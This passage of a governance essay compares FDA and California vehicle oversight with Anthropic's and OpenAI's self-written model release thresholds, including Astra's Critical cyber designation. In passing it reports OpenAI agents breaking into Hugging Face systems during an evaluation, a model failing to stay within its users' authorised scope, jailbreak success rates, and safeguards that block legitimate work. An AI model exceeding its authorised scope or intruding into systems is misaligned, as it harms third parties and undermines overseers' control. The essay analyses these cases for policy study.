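If the company also wants the software to detect blocked arteries, it needs a new submission, because the plan doesn't cover that new medical use. But a change outside the plan doesn't always need one. The ordinary test is whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and making the text of the alert slightly larger probably couldn't.

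The plan therefore works as a rule for expected changes, with a standard for everything else. The developer drafts the tests and limits because it knows the software best, and the FDA only has to judge whether they are good enough. This assumes, as Schuett and colleagues do for frontier AI, that regulators can assess a proposal more easily than they could write one.

The weak point comes afterwards, when the developer runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed. The FDA can inspect the developer's records, but it doesn't review each result before release. Unless the protocol prevents it, a developer could choose easy scans or repeat a failed test without disclosing it. As with the French employers who declared 49 workers, an outside check on the numbers can matter as much as the limit.

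### How well the theory fits

The FDA's plans fit the prediction that rules suit frequent, similar expansions. For example, if a plan takes 800 extra hours to prepare and each submission it replaces would have taken 250, the plan saves time from the fourth update onwards. A developer that expects only one update should file a submission instead, and a developer that can't yet describe its next update must do so.

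The number of authorised devices with plans would be weak evidence for this, because a developer can get a plan and never use it. It would be more useful to know how many updates developers release under each plan and whether those updates cause more problems than updates the FDA reviewed individually.

California fits the prediction less well. A company's tenth expansion to a new city needs the same minimum mileage and the same judgement about unreasonable risk as its second, whereas the theory suggests fixing more of the criterion by then. However, the tenth city may have snow, trams or steep hills that the first nine didn't, so the cases may not be similar enough to justify this.

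California's rules partly support the prediction that criteria become more specific as practice matures. An earlier version required the manufacturer to certify that it was satisfied its vehicle was safe, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. The 2026 rules keep that certificate and add minimum mileages, a list of topics for the safety case and a definition of "imminent hazard". California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive autonomous vehicle rules in the country.

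But the central test is still "unreasonable risk", and the DMV removed one of the measures that were easiest to count because it had proved to be a poor one. Drafters seem to be adding rules to the standard rather than replacing it. This doesn't show that the more detailed rules prevent more accidents, because the DMV changed many things at once and no comparable state kept the old rules.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

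Both regulators have an easier job than someone reviewing a general-purpose model. A car company must certify that its vehicles can't drive themselves outside their operational design domain, and the brain-scan software has one medical task, so reviewers can test a sample of the situations that matter. A general-purpose model might help a student with algebra, write software and manage a company's email, and its developer may not know most of the ways people will use it.

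Failures are also easier to count in these two fields than with language models. A collision leaves damage and often a police report, and California requires automated vehicles to save sensor data from the 30 seconds before it. A radiologist who reads the same scan as the software may notice a bleed that it missed. But if a criminal uses a language model to plan a fraud, the victim may never find out that a model was involved, and the developer may never hear about the fraud.

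Finally, the DMV, the FDA and the British transport secretary don't earn money from the products they approve. Companies run most of the tests, but these regulators decide whether the results are good enough for a permit or an approved plan. A developer of general-purpose models could copy the FDA's three-part plan, with its own list of expected changes and test limits. But without an outside body to approve the plan, the developer could also rewrite the limits whenever a new model failed them.

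## How frontier developers have written and applied their gates

Anthropic and OpenAI write the criteria for releasing their own models, decide whether the models meet them, and can change the criteria later. No similar company kept the old criteria to compare them with, so it makes sense to treat the two companies' decisions as case reports, which can show that an effect may occur but not how often it does.

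### Anthropic's early rules

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Anthropic's policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model gained a certain dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, deals mainly with people of modest means and expertise who want to make chemical or biological weapons. It led Anthropic to build filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what safeguards models at those levels would need.

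Much of the testing procedure consisted of rules. Anthropic had to run tests it had named in advance, at least every three months. It also had to leave a sixfold safety margin in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better training methods.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had missed some of these requirements. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The tests in one field weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, because Anthropic's methods couldn't predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its compliance.

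The precise wording made the lapses easy to spot. Finishing three days late breaks a three-month rule, but it wouldn't break a duty to test "regularly". But the wording also made the delay and the missing safety margin count equally as lapses, though the missing margin could have mattered far more.

Anthropic changed the policy the same month, and rewrote it completely in February 2026:

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
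|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests** | Named in advance | Chosen at the time, to show that a model is far from a threshold | Chosen at the time, as part of an overall argument about risk |
| **Timing** | Every three months | After six months of improvements or a fourfold rise in effective compute | A public risk report every three to six months |
| **Future safeguards** | Detailed lists for ASL-3 | Results that the safeguards must achieve | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
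| **If safeguards fall short** | No training or deployment | No training or deployment | A firm promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic's reasons for the 2024 changes closely match the theory of obsolescence. Its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them in advance. Fixed tests could also miss new risks or be too cautious.

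This supports the prediction that short-lived criteria should be less specific, although the only evidence for Anthropic's reasons is its own account. This also counts against the prediction that criteria become more specific as practice matures, because after more than two years of experience Anthropic was fixing less of the substance in advance. It was, however, fixing more of the procedure, including who approves a risk report and how many days outside reviewers have to comment on it.

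### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". "Acceptable" is a standard, but the consequence of not meeting it was fixed, because Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy the model.

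Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes that consequence depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model as needed in two situations. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

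Suppose Anthropic and a rival with weak safeguards are both about to finish highly capable models. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic could still choose to wait. In a later version, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

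- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
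- **Safeguards that one company can't provide.** The research organisation RAND describes the level of security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher ASLs so that they were easy to meet, but this would have defeated their purpose.

The first reason supports replacing fixed tests with judgement, but not dropping the promise to pause when Anthropic judges the risk too high. Anthropic defends dropping that promise by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, so it dropped the pledge without having tested it.

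Critics objected to the change. Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), presented it as a way to keep development moving quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if another developer had released one first. In a follow-up post on the details, he added that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

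The break-even calculation left out this reliance. The telephone company can redraft its limit of two errors with some staff time. But if people accept a job or support a law because they believe a company's promise, changing the promise harms them, however little time the redrafting takes, and makes the next promise less believable.

GovAI took a milder view. It thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow. Whether the change did more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic applied it and how other companies reacted.

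Readers also disputed whether the original promise had been unconditional. One commenter on Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussed an earlier essay that described if-then commitments as including delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". However, the same essay had warned that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone. Anthropic settles much of this dispute in version 3.0, where it says its previous policy applied regardless of what other developers did.

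### Claude Opus 5.5 and the weapons thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains how Anthropic applied two weapons thresholds. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

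For CB-2, Anthropic reasoned largely from precedent. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and hadn't overcome several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Reasoning from precedent saves work, as the theory predicts, but small differences can add up over many models. In a series of ten models, each 10% more capable than the one before, the last would be about 2.4 times as capable as the first. California's rule on top speeds avoids this problem by measuring every increase from the approved permit. Anthropic partly avoided it by also checking Opus 5.5 for specific weaknesses.

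The precedent was also uncertain. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic had judged "with some uncertainty" that CB-2 was not reached. In the earlier *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers Mythos 5, it had called the same judgement much less clear than for previous models.

Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold in May 2026, shortly before it released Mythos 5. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with experts, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the May change, a model reaches it only if it can replace scarce human expertise, enabling a well-funded team to complete a project that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

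Anthropic's revision makes the threshold harder to reach in one way and easier in another. The model must now give more help, so one that halved a team's work but still left it needing a specialist might meet the old wording and not the new one. But Anthropic also lowered the amount of harm required, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. A model that could replace the specialist for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 might therefore meet only the new wording. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) calls the new threshold strictly harder to pass, which is true only of the help required, though that change probably matters more for current models.

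It is also unclear how much crossing CB-2 would change in practice. Once a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It already released Opus 5.5 with "expanded biological safeguards". If those are roughly what the plan requires, Anthropic had less to gain from keeping the model below the threshold than one would think from the argument over the wording.

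### A twofold acceleration

Anthropic also asks whether its models have dramatically sped up AI research. In version 3.0, it set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that this threshold, though it sounds like a rule, could mean either twice as much progress in what AI systems can do or twice as much output per researcher. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first.

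The difference is large because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because doubling the input to research doesn't necessarily double its output.

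In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model can also cross it if progress is at least twice as fast as both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. In that case, automation must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

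Suppose growth would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, because two years of threefold growth now happen in one (3 × 3 = 9). But if ninefold growth is also the fastest that Anthropic saw before it had such tools, progress hasn't doubled against the second baseline, so the model doesn't cross the threshold. Anthropic requires this because the threshold is meant to detect AI research that keeps speeding itself up. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

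Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing the company's researchers, and that internal measures didn't show that AI had doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period. The factor of two was fixed in advance, but Anthropic had to judge how to measure overall progress, how fast it would have been without AI, and how much of the change to attribute to automation.

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. Their finding on this threshold also determines whether a model counts as "highly capable". The promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, and Anthropic must get an outside review if a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information. Anthropic's own judgement about its model therefore helps determine whether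 an outside review is required. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of its directors, the power to request a review even when the policy does not require one.

METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had ten working days of access to Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. It received no payment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic says that external testing produced findings consistent with its own, but METR says its work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

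The case is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic used its discretion in its own interest. Anthropic had a commercial reason to find that the model was below the threshold, but the finding may also have been correct. In February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 came out, it had already warned that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) argued that the decision to release that model was right, but that the process behind it was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a later model.

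### OpenAI's levels and the benefit of the doubt

OpenAI has used a similar framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, since December 2023. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

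The framework therefore fixes what each level requires of OpenAI, but lets OpenAI judge how capable the model is and how much protection is sufficient. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. It explained in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

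A simple calculation shows when this kind of precaution makes sense. Suppose p is the chance that a model really has the dangerous capability, H is the loss if a developer wrongly leaves out the safeguards, and D is the loss if it wrongly applies them. Applying them is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)D, which simplifies to

p > D / (D + H)

If H is 19 times D, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever p is above 5%, even if it thinks the capability is unlikely.

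"Cannot rule out" is vaguer than this because it doesn't say how small a chance would count as ruling something out. A strict reader could never rule anything out. The criterion also becomes more over-inclusive as models pass all the easy tests, since those tests can no longer show that a model is safe. Still, it helps with one problem of self-interest, which is that a developer that gains from doubt has little reason to resolve it.

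OpenAI tightened its controls when it was unsure. Anthropic did the same when it adopted ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, but it later treated Mythos 5.1 as below CB-2 despite some uncertainty. Anthropic might have thought the chance that the model had reached CB-2 was too small to matter, or that its existing safeguards were enough. Outsiders can't tell whether its two decisions were consistent, because it didn't state a probability.

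### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. It had concluded this the night before from several days of test results and expert opinions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the tests showed significant advances in cybersecurity and in the ability to write software independently.

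Another reason for OpenAI's caution was that in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links this incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra to OpenAI's work on stronger safeguards throughout training. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and isolation.

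On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover new security flaws and work out how to use them to attack "many well-protected systems", with no human directing each stage. Reviewers have to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones are well protected. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

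The designation did not block Astra's release. OpenAI began a limited rollout two days later and restricted the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. The National CIO Review reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a large improvement, but whether it is enough is a matter of judgement. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried five times would have about a 36% chance of getting at least one answer. Monitoring might catch that person after the second attempt, or the answer might be of little use. Astra would have met a fixed minimum of 90% on this measure, but a minimum of 95% would have blocked it. OpenAI instead judged the safeguards as a whole.

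The safeguards are also over-inclusive. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic made a similar choice with Opus 5.5, accepting a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards while it worked to reduce false alarms.

OpenAI's decision is some evidence against the prediction that developers use discretion in their own interest. It voluntarily placed Astra at the strictest level, which brought restrictions and delay. But the Hugging Face incident had already put OpenAI under scrutiny, and customers may also take "Critical" as a sign that a model is very powerful. OpenAI could still release the model, so the classification restricted it less than a ban would have.

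The next model is stronger evidence that a developer will sometimes hold a product back. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the scope its users authorised (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). High and Critical describe a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies, so a cyber capability threshold alone could have missed this problem, just as a mileage requirement would have missed the way Cruise's car behaved after its collision.

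The case has the same weakness as Astra's designation. OpenAI may have acted out of caution, or it may have expected another incident to harm it more than the delay would, in which case self-interest also favoured refusal.

### Laws that enforce a developer's own criteria

Until recently, a developer that broke such a framework mainly risked its reputation, but several laws now build on these frameworks. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must publish their reasons for any material change to it, and can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they break it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to have safety frameworks.

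The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter still write much of the criterion themselves, because they define their own levels of risk and decide which risks they will accept. They have to explain these choices in reports to the EU's AI Office, which doesn't profit from the release.

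These laws may also give developers a reason to write vaguely. If a law penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks, a company that promises to test every three months risks a penalty if it finishes three days late, but one that promises to test "at appropriate intervals" almost certainly doesn't, even if it tests less often. A regulator can reduce this incentive by setting a minimum level of detail or by refusing frameworks that are too vague to check.

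Anthropic keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework, which helps it meet legal requirements, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The two documents may define the same words differently. California law counts a risk as catastrophic if, among other conditions, a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Changing that policy therefore doesn't necessarily change what a court could hold Anthropic to.

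### Poor fit or rising cost

Developers may have loosened their thresholds because the thresholds no longer fitted the technology, or because they became too costly to keep. Both explanations can account for nearly everything that happened:

| What happened | If the threshold no longer fitted | If it became costly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic replaced detailed lists with arguments | The lists went out of date | Arguments leave more room to approve a model |
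| It exempted threats from sophisticated insiders in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3 | It looked closely at the requirement once it had to apply it | It would have had to meet the requirement |
| It rewrote CB-2 shortly before releasing Mythos 5 | Borderline models expose flaws in a definition | Borderline models are the ones a threshold may block |
| It dropped the pledge to pause | Pausing alone would no longer make the world safer | Pausing alone would help its competitors |
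| OpenAI placed Astra at Critical | The threshold still fitted | It could release the model anyway |

The timing of the changes looks suspicious, but people often discover that a definition is unclear only when they have to apply it to a difficult case. The telephone company might not notice that "serious error" is ambiguous until an agent has made two or three of them, depending on how the reviewers count.

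Anthropic loosened some requirements in its policy, but it also added a threshold for AI research, public risk reports and a stronger role for its trust. A simple count of these changes would be a poor measure of whether the policy became stricter overall, because it would give a new reporting duty the same weight as the loss of the pledge to pause.

The evidence is clearest for the pledge, because Anthropic itself gave the difficulty of acting alone as a reason for changing it. Anthropic argues that acting alone would mainly harm society, through the influence of less careful developers, while its critics suspect that the company was protecting its own position. Either concern would lead to the same change.

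Suppose a reader initially considers poor fit and cost equally likely explanations, and finds each row of the table 1.2 times as likely if cost is the true one. Five independent rows would raise the probability of the cost explanation from 50% to about 71%. The true increase should be smaller because the rows aren't independent. Four of them concern one company, and the same few executives, competitors and models influenced several of the decisions. A reader who thought each row slightly more likely under poor fit would end up favoring that explanation instead.

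Researchers could separate the effects of these two pressures by comparing a developer whose thresholds had gone out of date but would not have delayed any of its products with one whose thresholds still worked well but would have delayed a product. The 12 companies with frameworks don't provide this comparison. They build similar systems, compete with one another and have borrowed from one another's policies, so their thresholds tend to go out of date and start to delay products at the same time.
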